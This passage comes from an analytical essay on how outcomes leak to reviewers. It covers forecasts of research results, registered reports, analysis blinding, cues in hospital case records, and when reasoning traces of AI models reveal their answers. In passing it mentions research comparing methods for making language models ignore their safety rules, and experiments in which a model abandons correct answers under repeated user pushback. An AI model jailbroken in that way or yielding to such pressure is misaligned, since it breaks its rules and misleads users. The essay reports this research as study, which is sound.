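The experts were much better than the models at judging when they could predict a result. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible they rated a question, although it was higher on questions that the *experts* considered feasible. Some results could therefore be predicted, but mostly in a minority of experiments whose outcomes follow from established principles. A reviewer's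 correct guess about one of those experiments is no reason to suspect a leak.

To prevent models from recalling results, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after March 2025 and turned off web search. A single cutoff date is a crude safeguard for 15 models with different training data, and results often circulate before the paper is published. To limit leaked details, the researchers had experts check that each description was precise enough to reason from without revealing the answer. But the people who wrote the descriptions had read the results, so their choice of what to include may still have hinted at the answer. Accuracy was so low that neither problem can have been large on average, though either could account for some of the correct answers.

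**Ideas in AI research.** In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of standard tests. A typical pair might be two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. This system chose the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

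Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but 50% is a slightly unfair baseline. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, in a different order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed, so tossing a coin each time would score 25%. The untrained models may therefore have known a little, or they may have picked the same idea both times without knowing which was right.

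On 45 pairs about language technology, the system was right 64% of the time and a majority vote of five experts was right 49% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. When Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, these experts reached 60%. The comparison suggests that the system is at least as good as the experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show how much better it is, if at all.

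The pairs came from finished papers, which creates an obvious cue. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to its rivals, so anyone who can tell which idea is the paper's own should usually pick that one. The descriptions could leak too, because a language model wrote them after reading papers that contained the results. Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

- They told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out the results.
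- They took the description of each rival method from the paper that had introduced it, since a competitor's account might be unflattering.
- They removed dates, then checked whether the system did better when the newer idea had won. Its accuracy hardly changed.
- They added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which did not mislead the system.
- They checked whether it favoured longer descriptions and found a slight bias.

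The second and third precautions are the most reassuring. A system that merely picked the newer idea would have done very well on one group of pairs and very badly on the other. Wen and colleagues also point out that the older model GPT-3.5 reached only 54% after the same training, so the descriptions contained no simple giveaway. A stronger model could still have found a subtle giveaway.

To prevent recall, the study required at least one idea in each test pair to have appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and it restricted the search tool to earlier papers. The model could know how the older idea had performed elsewhere, but so could any researcher at the time, so using that knowledge still counts as foresight. The best check used 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, and the system scored 63.6% on them, compared with 77% on the main test. Leaked details or recall may have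 inflated the main score, or the unpublished ideas may have been harder to compare. The 63.6% figure is the safer estimate of foresight, though it is based on few ideas.

**Economics experiments.** Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided most leaked details by using documents that researchers filed in public registries before they had results. The main sample has 1,459 questions about 36 papers. A typical question asks how much a treatment will change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something.

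The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers that had come out since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for the other papers' average and 0.040 for always forecasting zero. Astra's mean squared error was therefore about 40% lower than that of the other papers' average. The comparison slightly favours the average, because it used results that no forecaster could have had at the time.

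The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside them. These estimates were better than those in the natural sciences, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so the comparison doesn't show which field is easier to predict.

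Vivalt's protection against recall was unusually thorough. Vivalt used only papers that came out after each model's training data ended, and also searched for earlier disclosures of their results. Some had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report, so a paper's publication date is not enough to show that its results were absent from a model's training data. Vivalt excluded every paper with a possible disclosure, even if it concerned only one outcome. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered a result. They reported no memories of the papers that passed the search, but recognised some that had failed it.

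A model could still use a result it had partly memorized without reporting it. If this had happened often, a few papers with suspiciously accurate forecasts would probably account for much of the models' advantage. Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample, and the models still beat the average from the other papers.

Two of the registered plans contained statistics from the main study. The plan for a trial of an AI tutor called Khanmigo, for example, gave the actual numbers of students and the time they had spent on the platform. Vivalt deleted these statistics before asking for forecasts. Another five plans described findings from pilot studies. These findings count as foresight in the sense used here, because the researchers had them before the main study began, but they could make the forecasts look more skilful than they were. Excluding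 the studies with pilot findings left only 251 of the 862 recent questions. On those, Astra's squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for the other papers' average, so the pilots don't explain its success.

Vivalt acknowledges that researchers may have revised some plans after seeing results. This makes another finding harder to interpret: models generally made better forecasts from longer plans. Longer plans may contain more legitimate information or belong to studies that are easier to predict, but they could also be longer because someone updated them as results came in.

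Of the three projects, Vivalt's gives the clearest evidence that models can predict results from a plan alone. Its forecasts, made without the redacted text, are also half of the machine test described earlier. A journal could complete the test by giving the models the finished manuscripts with the results removed and measuring how much the forecasts improve, provided the results were too recent for the models to recall.

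### Reviewing the plan first

Registered Reports prevent this leak because reviewers assess the plan before the study is run, when there is no final sample size, dropout or convenient second experiment to learn from. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that the approved plan later becomes the introduction and methods of the published paper. Researchers can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer the format.

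Ordinary preregistration doesn't give the same protection if reviewers read a methods section written after the study. Findley and colleagues cite a follow-up in neurology which found that papers diverged considerably from their registered plans. For a finished study, a journal could replace the methods section with the registered plan, as the registry stored it before data collection. This would remove most of the cues described above, but it works only if the plan is detailed enough to review, and many are not.

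The guarantee also weakens when the data already exist. Suppose a team proposes a Registered Report based on a national survey it has used before. The team may know from earlier work that the answers to two questions are correlated, and may choose its hypothesis accordingly. The reviewers see a plan with no results, but the hypothesis carries information about the outcome. In the political science pilot described earlier, two papers collected their data after review, which protected them from this problem. The third used existing data, so its protection depended on its authors not knowing what the data showed. The pilot's rule against results already in circulation stops reviewers from looking up a result, but it doesn't remove cues in the manuscript.

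An organisation that holds the data can restore much of the protection by releasing the key variables only after the journal has accepted the plan. The authors may still have learned something from other people's papers based on the same survey. Some of this is public knowledge and counts as foresight, as long as the reviewers know it too.

Reviewers eventually need the details that a redactor wants to hide. Ballantyne and Celniker defend the kind of two-stage review described earlier by pointing out that information irrelevant to one task can be relevant to a later one. For the trial that stopped at 200, reviewers need the planned sample and the stopping rule in the first stage to judge whether the design was sound, and the number reached in the second to judge how precise the result is. They can likewise see planned exclusions and tests in the first stage, and actual exclusions and unplanned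 tests in the second.

### Hiding the result from the analyst

Even when a study is reviewed in stages, researchers can make choices that depend on the result. Analysis blinding addresses this by hiding the key effect from the person who analyses the data. Particle physicists and cosmologists have used versions of it for years, and it can also work for simpler experiments.

Suppose 200 children take part in a trial of a reading course, half of them in the control group. Before the analysis, a colleague copies the data and, in the copy, shuffles the labels that show which children took the course. Each child's age, earlier marks and final score stay together, so the analyst can still spot a score of 940 on a test marked out of 100, see how many scores are missing, and decide how to adjust for age. But any difference between the two groups in the shuffled copy is due to chance. The analyst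 settles the exclusions and the statistical model, writes the code and hands it over. The colleague then runs it on the real data.

If the group labels are shuffled, the analyst can't check anything that depends on the real groups, such as whether more children dropped out of the course than out of the control group. An alternative is to leave the labels alone and add a secret number to every score in one group. If the course raised scores by 4 points and the secret number added to the course group is −7, the analyst sees a fall of 3 points and can't tell whether the course raised or lowered scores. The analyst can still compare the real groups' dropout and the spread of their scores. But uneven dropout is also a cue to the result, as it would be for a reviewer.

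Neither method hides everything. If the course had an enormous effect, the scores of all 200 children might form two separate clusters, which shuffling would not remove. The analyst would suspect that the course had made a difference. A secret number helps only if it is large enough to disguise any plausible effect and the analyst has never seen the real scores.

Authors can also use analysis blinding to make a manuscript safer for results-free review. If they write the introduction and methods while the effect is still hidden, it can't influence their exclusions, their choice of tests or the wording of their hypothesis. Blinding does not help with decisions someone else has already made from the real data. For example, an analyst with shuffled labels would still know that the trial planned for 400 patients had stopped at 200.

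## Studies of case records: what notes and timing give away

Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient's bowel on Monday and the patient dies on Friday. A reviewer will judge the decision to operate, so the hospital removes the entry that records the death. The rest of the file shows six blood tests on Wednesday night, a consultant's visit at three in the morning and a transfer to intensive care. On Thursday the surgeon added a paragraph to Monday's note saying that the patient had understood the risks. The entries stop on Friday morning, and there is no discharge letter.

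The reviewer will easily work out how the case ended. Most of these cues arose after the decision, so they count as leakage. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often doctors add defensive passages like Thursday's, or how often reviewers recognise them. They have measured several of the other cues, mostly by testing how well a computer can predict outcomes from them.

### When doctors order tests

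Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind.

Two consecutive measurements were usable for 210 of the tests. For 174 of these, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those, the timing predicted better than the result. The table shows the pattern for the white blood cell count, a common test that can point to infection.

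| Normal count | Three-year survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick, and doctors seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them. Routine sampling also explains some of the night-time pattern. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) points out that hospitals collect routine samples early so that the results are ready for the morning round. A 4 am test may therefore show only that the patient was in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained part, but not all, of the association between the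 hour of a test and survival.

Whether a patient had a test at all was also associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test usually had worse survival than those who didn't, but they had better survival for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

A reviewer would learn less from when tests were ordered than these figures suggest. The figures compare people at a check-up with people in intensive care, and a reviewer who has the file already knows which kind of patient it describes. A test that a doctor ordered before the decision is also legitimate evidence, however strongly its timing predicts death. Agniel and colleagues did not examine a particular decision, so their results show how strong the signal is but not how much of it would be leakage.

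The same caution applies to the amount of material in a file. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale) had 5 times as many days with laboratory results and nearly 7 times as many with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class. A thick file may therefore describe someone who was obviously ill from the start, but it is suspicious if the extra records begin just after the decision.

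### How nurses chart

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before standard measurements show it, so they check on the patient more often and write more down. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a program that predicts deterioration from these habits. Its inputs include how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The researchers developed it on 217,166 hospital stays. Given a patient who would deteriorate within 24 hours and one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk about 95% of the time.

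Rossetti and colleagues then randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to receive the program's risk score or to carry on as usual. Across 60,893 stays, patients whose teams saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital. This suggests that the charting contained information the rest of the team had not been using. The researchers likewise say that the patterns are not evident to other staff.

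A reviewer would probably miss them too. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the program's design, explains that colleagues rarely open the comments nurses attach to their charts. Staff could once put coloured paper in the front of a paper chart or circle a worrying value in red, but electronic records have no equally visible signal. Most reviewers will therefore notice a transfer to intensive care or a consultant's visit at night but miss an extra blood pressure reading at 2.40 am, whereas software can use both kinds of cue.

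Gaps in a chart are hard to interpret without knowing the ward. In *Standard practices in cardiac monitoring* (2024), intensive care nurses told interviewers that they charted heart monitoring only when something significant happened. On such a unit, a blank is a better sign than an entry. But in *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration* (2024), a study of three hospitals on the Kenyan coast, 70% of 405 patients had no respiratory rate recorded in the 24 hours before they deteriorated or died. A reviewer can't treat that blank as a sign of death, because the measurement may have been missing just as often for patients who recovered.

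The point where a record stops is easier to notice. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* looked at people with advanced lung cancer whose deaths were missing from a research database. Their last activity in the database was within one month of death for 39% of them and within four months for 74%. Records also stop when living patients move away or change hospitals, so an abrupt end is only a hint that the patient died, though it is a very strong hint when a hospital file breaks off in intensive care.

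### Codes and orders from after the event

Prediction models provide the clearest measurements of how much late entries reveal about the outcome. Ramadan and colleagues trained three models to predict death in hospital from billing codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to an American hospital. Coders finalise these codes after the stay ends. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the models assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 97% of the time. They outperformed published models that had also used much of the rest of the record.

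The codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors, and no reviewer would overlook them. One model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which a human reader would be unlikely to connect with survival. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff take the trouble to document a scratched eye when the patient is otherwise stable.

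Of 92 published models that predicted events within an admission from this hospital's data, 37 made this mistake, using codes from the same admission despite explicit warnings in the documentation. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) explains that these codes usually carry no time of diagnosis. A redactor can therefore seldom remove only the late ones, and usually has to delete the whole list. The reviewer then can't see long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which the doctor knew about, unless the redactor can recover them from earlier admissions.

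Earlier codes need checking too, because staff may enter a code again each time they refer to the same event. A second code for a suicide attempt, for example, may record a new attempt or a follow-up visit for the first. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* (2024) warns that models which predict suicide attempts from past codes are highly susceptible to this kind of leakage. The study distinguishes new attempts from follow-up visits by where the visit took place and how much time had passed, and a redactor could do the same.

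Orders can reveal good outcomes as well as bad ones. Lasko and colleagues give the example of weaning a patient from a ventilator, which typically happens near discharge. Redactors who look only for signs of a bad outcome will leave such entries in, and reviewers may then assume that patients whose files lack them did badly.

### How the case reached the reviewer

A reviewer who knows why a hospital picked a case may be able to guess the outcome without any of these cues. McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, observe that supposed diagnostic errors often come to light when the patient unexpectedly turns out to have had a different disease from the one being treated. In one of their cases, doctors treated a 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain for a possible heart attack, and she died of a tear in the aorta. An expert who discussed the published case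 judged that the doctors had missed the diagnosis, partly because of a small calcium deposit on her chest X-ray that the editors had to magnify for readers to see.

McNutt and colleagues used a rough calculation to show why the original decision may have been sound. They assumed at least 250 patients with a threatened or actual heart attack for each one with a torn aorta. They assumed that finding the tear promptly would always save the patient, and that delaying treatment to look for it would cause death or a heart attack in an extra 1% of the other patients. On those figures, looking for a tear in every patient would harm two or three patients for each one it saved.

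If a panel reviews only surprises, the selection reveals the outcome and leaves out the other 250 cases, which made the decision reasonable. McNutt and colleagues recommend hiding the outcome and having an independent panel assess the process of care. This is good advice, but it would achieve little here if the panel knew that every case on its list had ended in a surprise.

The way cases are selected for review can reveal more than that the outcome was bad. *Perinatal death beyond 41 weeks pregnancy* describes a Dutch programme in which local teams review deaths around the time of birth. The teams don't always manage to discuss every death, and they may choose a case because of its impact on the staff involved. Anyone who knows this can guess that a case on the agenda upset the people who handled it.

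### The Norwegian breech audit

The Norwegian study introduced earlier, *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, dealt with selection by including births that had ended well. For each baby who died, the researchers looked for two survivors born at the same hospital, at about the same time and by the same method. After exclusions, they compared 19 hospital births that ended in death with 29 that did not.

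Two of the researchers read the full hospital records, including any autopsy reports. The two blinded outside obstetricians judged the care, predicted whether each child had died, and said whether a planned caesarean would have prevented the death if there had been one. They answered the caesarean question for every birth, so it did not reveal which children had died. All four examiners then met and agreed on final ratings. They rated the care suboptimal in 7 of the 19 fatal cases (37%) and 2 of the 29 others (7%).

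The first author, who wrote the summaries, was one of the two who had read the full records. The examiners also had copies of the fetal heart tracings, which limited the bias this could introduce. In six of the seven fatal cases with suboptimal care, the criticism was that staff had responded badly to an abnormal heart rate. The examiners could see the heart rate on the tracing, but they depended on the summary for how staff had responded.

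Details of the care also hinted at the outcome. Among vaginal births, doctors used forceps to deliver the head in 7 of the 10 that ended in death and 5 of the 14 that did not. Two emergency caesareans followed a prolapsed umbilical cord, and both babies died. These facts are legitimate evidence about how the staff managed the birth, but they are leakage when the question is whether to plan a caesarean, because that decision had to be made before labour.

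The completeness of the notes also differed between deaths and survivors. Among births where labour had begun, the records of all 16 deaths showed whether a paediatrician had been present, while 5 of the 23 survivors' records did not. The numbers are small, but we would expect this if staff document a birth more carefully once it has gone wrong.

The outside examiners' unpublished predictions could have shown how much any leakage mattered. Near-perfect predictions would have meant that the examiners effectively knew who had died. Predictions no better than chance would have been reassuring, although with 19 deaths and 29 survivors, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the two groups. Interpreting anything in between would have required a comparison group to separate leakage from foresight.

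The consensus meeting compromised the blinding more than the summaries did. Two of the four people in the room knew which babies had died, and the article gives only the ratings that all four agreed on, so the 37% and 7% are not the results of a blinded review. They may still be right, because poor care does cause deaths. But the difference would no longer be statistically significant if knowledge of the outcome accounted for just two of the seven criticisms, because the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.10 on the same test.

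The researchers will share their data on reasonable request, subject to approval. If the examiners' original questionnaires survive, someone could still publish the blinded ratings separately from the predictions.

### A Danish audit that reported its guesses

Lone Krebs, one of the two outside examiners, had already worked on an audit that did report predictions. In *Are intrapartum and neonatal deaths in breech delivery at term potentially avoidable?*, Krebs, Langhoff-Roos and Bødker studied all 12 deaths of normally formed babies in term breech births in Denmark from 1982 to 1992, along with matched survivors. Eleven obstetricians read an account of each birth that stopped when the baby had emerged as far as the navel, then said whether they thought the baby had died and whether such a death was potentially avoidable.

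*Delivering interventions to reduce the global burden of stillbirths*, a review that summarises the audit, reports that the majority guessed "died" for 42% of the babies who had died and 9% of those who had survived. This gap of 33 percentage points is larger than any in the earlier table of guess tests, but those tests mostly counted individual guesses, and a majority vote among eleven people cancels out many individual errors. The gap also has a margin of error of about 30 points, because there were only 12 deaths.

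Some or all of the gap may be foresight, which nobody measured. The majority wrongly expected the baby to live in 7 of the 12 fatal cases, so stopping the account before the head was born did leave the outcome in doubt.

The Norwegian article reports that the Danish obstetricians found suboptimal care in 42% of the deaths and 30% of the survivors, a much smaller difference than Norway's 37% and 7%. Unblinded colleagues in the consensus meeting could have widened the Norwegian gap, as could better routine care in the later period, the explanation the Norwegian researchers prefer. Because the two audits cover different countries and decades, we can't tell from comparing them which explanation is right.

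### Cutting the record at the decision

Cutting the case file short removes later tests, transfers and notes together, so it deals with more cues than any other remedy. The cutoff must not depend on the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common error in prediction research, in which records end at onset for patients who develop a condition and at discharge for everyone else, so the length of a record reveals the patient's group.

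A cut-off that suits one study can reveal the outcome to reviewers in another. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes* (2026), a study of heart attack patients, counted nursing entries for the first 48 hours or until the first adverse outcome, discharge or death, whichever came soonest. This excludes entries that staff made in response to the outcome. But if a hospital prepared files for reviewers in the same way, a file that stopped after nine hours would suggest an early adverse outcome or death. The seven-day limit in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* has a similar but milder weakness, because a patient who dies on the third day leaves only three days of notes.

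Ending the file at the decision removes everything the reviewer could have learned from what happened next. If the file ends when the doctor prescribes antibiotics, the reviewer cannot tell whether the doctor checked that they were working. If follow-up is part of the review, the panel can release the file in stages and lock the mark for each decision before showing the next part.

### Summaries by someone who does not know the ending

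A summary can leave out stray cues that would survive in a raw file, provided its writer cannot slant it. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* (Byrne, Toarta and colleagues, 2018) explains how the slant could arise. The HEART score estimates the risk to a patient with chest pain, and it gives up to two points for how suspicious the patient's history sounds. A researcher scoring old records who knows that a patient later had a heart attack may find the history more suspicious. Byrne and colleagues planned to exclude any study of old records whose assessors were not blinded to the outcome. Their argument is convincing, but they do not measure the bias.

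Anyone who writes an account of a case from the whole file will learn the outcome, so someone else must first remove it from the file. The Dutch programme needs no writer because its software builds an anonymous account of each case from a national registry. But staff who knew the outcome may have filled in the registry, and its fixed fields leave little room for a doctor's reasons for waiting.

A blinded writer can also leave out an early sign because it seemed unimportant. The decision-maker may have had the same impression, and the reviewer needs to judge that impression, so the raw observations should accompany the summary. Strict writing rules also help, as the CAP trial's revised summaries showed.

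### Adding matched cases that ended well

Adding cases with good outcomes to a review does not remove any information from the files. The weekend-admission protocol goes further and samples 4,000 admissions at random, partly so that the outcome cannot influence which cases are reviewed. The protocol cites an earlier review of deaths in which only 3.6% of 3,400 records were avoidable deaths. Random sampling suits a study of ordinary care, but a panel studying a rare disaster would have to read thousands of uneventful files to find a few relevant ones.

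Matching is more efficient, but it can hide part of the care under review. The Norwegian researchers matched births on the method actually used, so emergency caesareans were about equally common among the deaths and the survivors. This kept the method from being a cue to the outcome, but it also meant the researchers could not tell whether babies died because doctors switched to a caesarean too rarely. The Danish researchers matched on the *planned* method, so those switches can still be compared. Matching on facts from before the decision is generally safer.

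### Coarser dates

The Boston data suggest that neither removing dates, which hides weekends, nor removing clock times, which hides calls in the night, would be enough to prevent leakage. When Agniel and colleagues compared single predictors of three-year survival, the interval since the previous test was the best predictor for 76 of 210 tests, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. A file that replaces dates with "day 3" and "day 4" still shows that the tests were close together.

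Which timing detail to blur depends on the outcome. For readmission within 30 days, the hour was the best single predictor for 46 of 107 tests and the interval for only 11, so blurring the hour would remove more of the signal than blurring the interval. These rankings come from software applied to whole hospital populations, and a reviewer reading one file may respond to different cues.

It is even harder to conceal how often staff tested a patient. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) filled in missing laboratory results with estimates before making its predictions, but the model still had partial access to the pattern of testing. Showing such estimates to human reviewers would be worse than leaking the testing pattern, because the results would be invented.

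Blurred times also prevent reviewers from judging delay, which is often the main question. The weekend-admission researchers left the dates in for this reason. They could instead have given times as hours from arrival, such as antibiotics given "after 5 hours", which would have shown the delay but hidden the day of the week. A cluster of tests would still be visible. If those tests came after the decision, only ending the record earlier will remove them.

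## Experiments on reasoning traces: how early the answer shows

In a case record, most clues to the outcome come after the decision under review, so a redactor can remove many of them by ending the file at that decision. A reasoning trace has no such cutoff, because the model works out its answer in the same text that the evaluator has to judge, and often states it well before the last line.

### One trace, line by line

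Suppose a model has to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The options are A (33), B (47), C (53) and D (60). It writes:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53.
2. Wait, I counted the multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of them.
3. So the total is 53 − 6 = 47.
4. Check in blocks of 15: each block has 7 such numbers, so there are 42 up to 90. Then 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 bring it to 47.
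5. A leaves out numbers such as 5 and 10, C counts 15 twice, and D is larger still.
6. The answer is B.

Deleting line 6 hides very little. Line 3 gives the result, and line 4 repeats it as a check. If a redactor deletes both, line 5 still rules out every option except B. If the redactor deletes line 5 too, the reader can still get the result by subtracting 6 from 53. Showing only line 1 does hide the answer, but a judge would then think the model had chosen C.

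The trace also contains clues about whether the answer is right, such as the mistake the model caught in line 2 and the two methods that gave the same total. A judge could find these reassuring without knowing which option the model chose, or could see that it chose 47 without knowing whether 47 is correct. The answer and its correctness are therefore separate things to hide, and different cues reveal them.

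### Where the answer first appears

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much of a trace comes after the model first produces an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and a language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. Depending on the model, 17% to 48% of the text came after the first candidate. Most of this later text was rechecking, and over 90% of the time the next candidate repeated the previous one. The first candidate came earlier on easier problems.

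Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, looked for the first statement of the *correct* answer. They split each trace into ten segments of roughly equal length and gave longer and longer openings to a weaker model, which had to answer the same question. In one condition the weaker model answered at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first. The questions came from three benchmarks:

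- AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.
- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.
- ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house and what each person owns.

For AIME, a program searched for the correct answer as a standalone number. This search can find a match too early, because an answer such as 12 may appear in unrelated arithmetic. The other two benchmarks needed a language-model judge. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) explains that a simple search fails on multiple-choice questions because a trace may argue for an option without naming its letter. Cheng and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and told it to find the earliest segment containing the whole answer in one continuous statement, without solving the problem or piecing together hints. They checked 50 of its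 decisions on each benchmark by hand and agreed with all of them, which suggests that errors were rare, although a sample this small could easily miss an error rate of 1%.

On AIME, when the weaker model had to answer without thinking, 94.5% of its first correct answers came in or after the segment that stated the answer. Coincidental matches could inflate this figure by making the answer seem to be stated earlier than it was. Still, cutting these traces before that segment would hide the answer from most judges that respond without thinking.

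The match was looser on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the weaker model's first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. The trace hadn't necessarily implied the answer by then, because the weaker model may have been able to answer without the trace or may have guessed, and it had a new try with each segment. On ZebraLogic the figure was 40.1%, but by the time the weaker model first succeeded, the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the solution's parts. Removing only the complete solution would therefore leave most of those parts in the trace.

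Letting the weaker model think made a large difference. On AIME, 88% of its first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. It could have solved some of these problems unaided, since the four weaker models scored between 16% and 46% on their own. But Cheng and colleagues found 494 cases in which the model failed without the trace and succeeded when given an opening that did not contain the answer. About half of these openings contained only an approach, such as a way of splitting the problem into cases, and most of the others contained partial results.

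A judge may not need the question to tell which answer a trace reached. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the judge described earlier named the option from the trace alone, or answered "N" if there was no clear conclusion. The researchers gave 260 of the traces to a second judge, GPT-4o, with the same instructions. For the 100 traces that had reached the correct option before the model gave a wrong final answer, GPT-4o reported the same letter as the first judge 86 times, no conclusion 13 times and a different letter once. On the other traces, the two judges agreed at least 90% of the time. The first judge had already found a conclusion in all 260 traces, so 86% is not an estimate of how many traces reveal their answer.

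Those 100 traces also show that a judge can correctly identify a trace's conclusion and still be wrong about the final answer. The researchers produced mismatches between the two by having a user challenge the model's correct answers over eight rounds. When Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer, its trace still supported that answer about half the time. Such mismatches are probably less common when nobody is pressing the model to change its answer.

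A trace can also contain the correct answer even though the grader marked it wrong. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models made smaller by setting many of their weights to zero. These models often kept writing until they reached the length limit, which counted as a wrong answer. The researchers searched the unfinished traces for the correct answer in a box, after words such as "the answer is", or at the end of a sentence with a cue such as "thus" or "we get". On 250 traces from one model, this rule agreed with a separate language-model judge 96% of the time (kappa 0.90).

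With 60% of the models' weights removed, about 40% of the unfinished traces on hard maths problems contained the correct answer. In those traces, the answer typically first appeared after about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 12% to 13% of the way through. This second figure is low partly because the models kept generating text for so long afterwards, often in loops. A judge who read one of these traces without its grade might reasonably assume the model had succeeded.

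### Cues to whether the answer is right

Wrong traces tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped a great deal, so length only weakly indicates whether a single trace is wrong, but it could still affect average marks over thousands of traces.

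*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedges and words such as "alternatively" were more frequent in wrong responses, even after weighting by length. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports the same for "might" and "I think", and that "because" and "therefore" were more common in correct reasoning.

Question difficulty could explain much of this. Hard questions produce longer, more hesitant traces and more mistakes. An evaluator who has the question can often see that it is hard, which counts as foresight. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusted for the question, the model and the length of the trace. On one set of tasks, wrong answers still contained more hedging than right ones (p = 0.0007). On another, the result was inconclusive. Self-corrections showed no clear difference on either set.

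Backtracking is harder to interpret. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that wrong traces on AIME problems spent more of their later stages on revision, even when the researchers compared traces at the same fraction of their length. But by one measure, correct traces on the 2024 problems had their first substantial backtrack earlier than wrong ones, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000.

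Counting words such as "wait" and "but" is a crude way to find backtracking. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", where "but" doesn't mark a revision. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after a model had settled on its answer. How models use these words also varies with how developers train them. Software found all of these patterns, so the studies don't show that a judge would notice them.

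### What the activations show first

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, can reveal its answer before its words do. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. They interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately. Finally, they asked a separate language model to read the text and name an option only if the trace had committed to one.

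On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interrupted model predicted the final answer much earlier than the text reader did. On difficult science questions the gap was smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1, one of the two main models, all three methods improved at about the same rate. Some of the text reader's delay was inevitable because it had instructions to wait for a commitment to an answer. The interrupted model may have already known the answers to the easier questions. If so, a judge with the same knowledge would know them too, and redacting the trace could not prevent that.

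In the same study, backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's expected answer, but they did not reliably coincide with the shift. A judge may therefore be able to infer from backtracking that the question was difficult for the model, but not when its expected answer changed.

Other probes predict whether the answer will be correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested one on the passages leading up to each intermediate answer. For one model on maths problems, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage and 79% accurate at its best. Probes trained on maths did much worse on logic puzzles.

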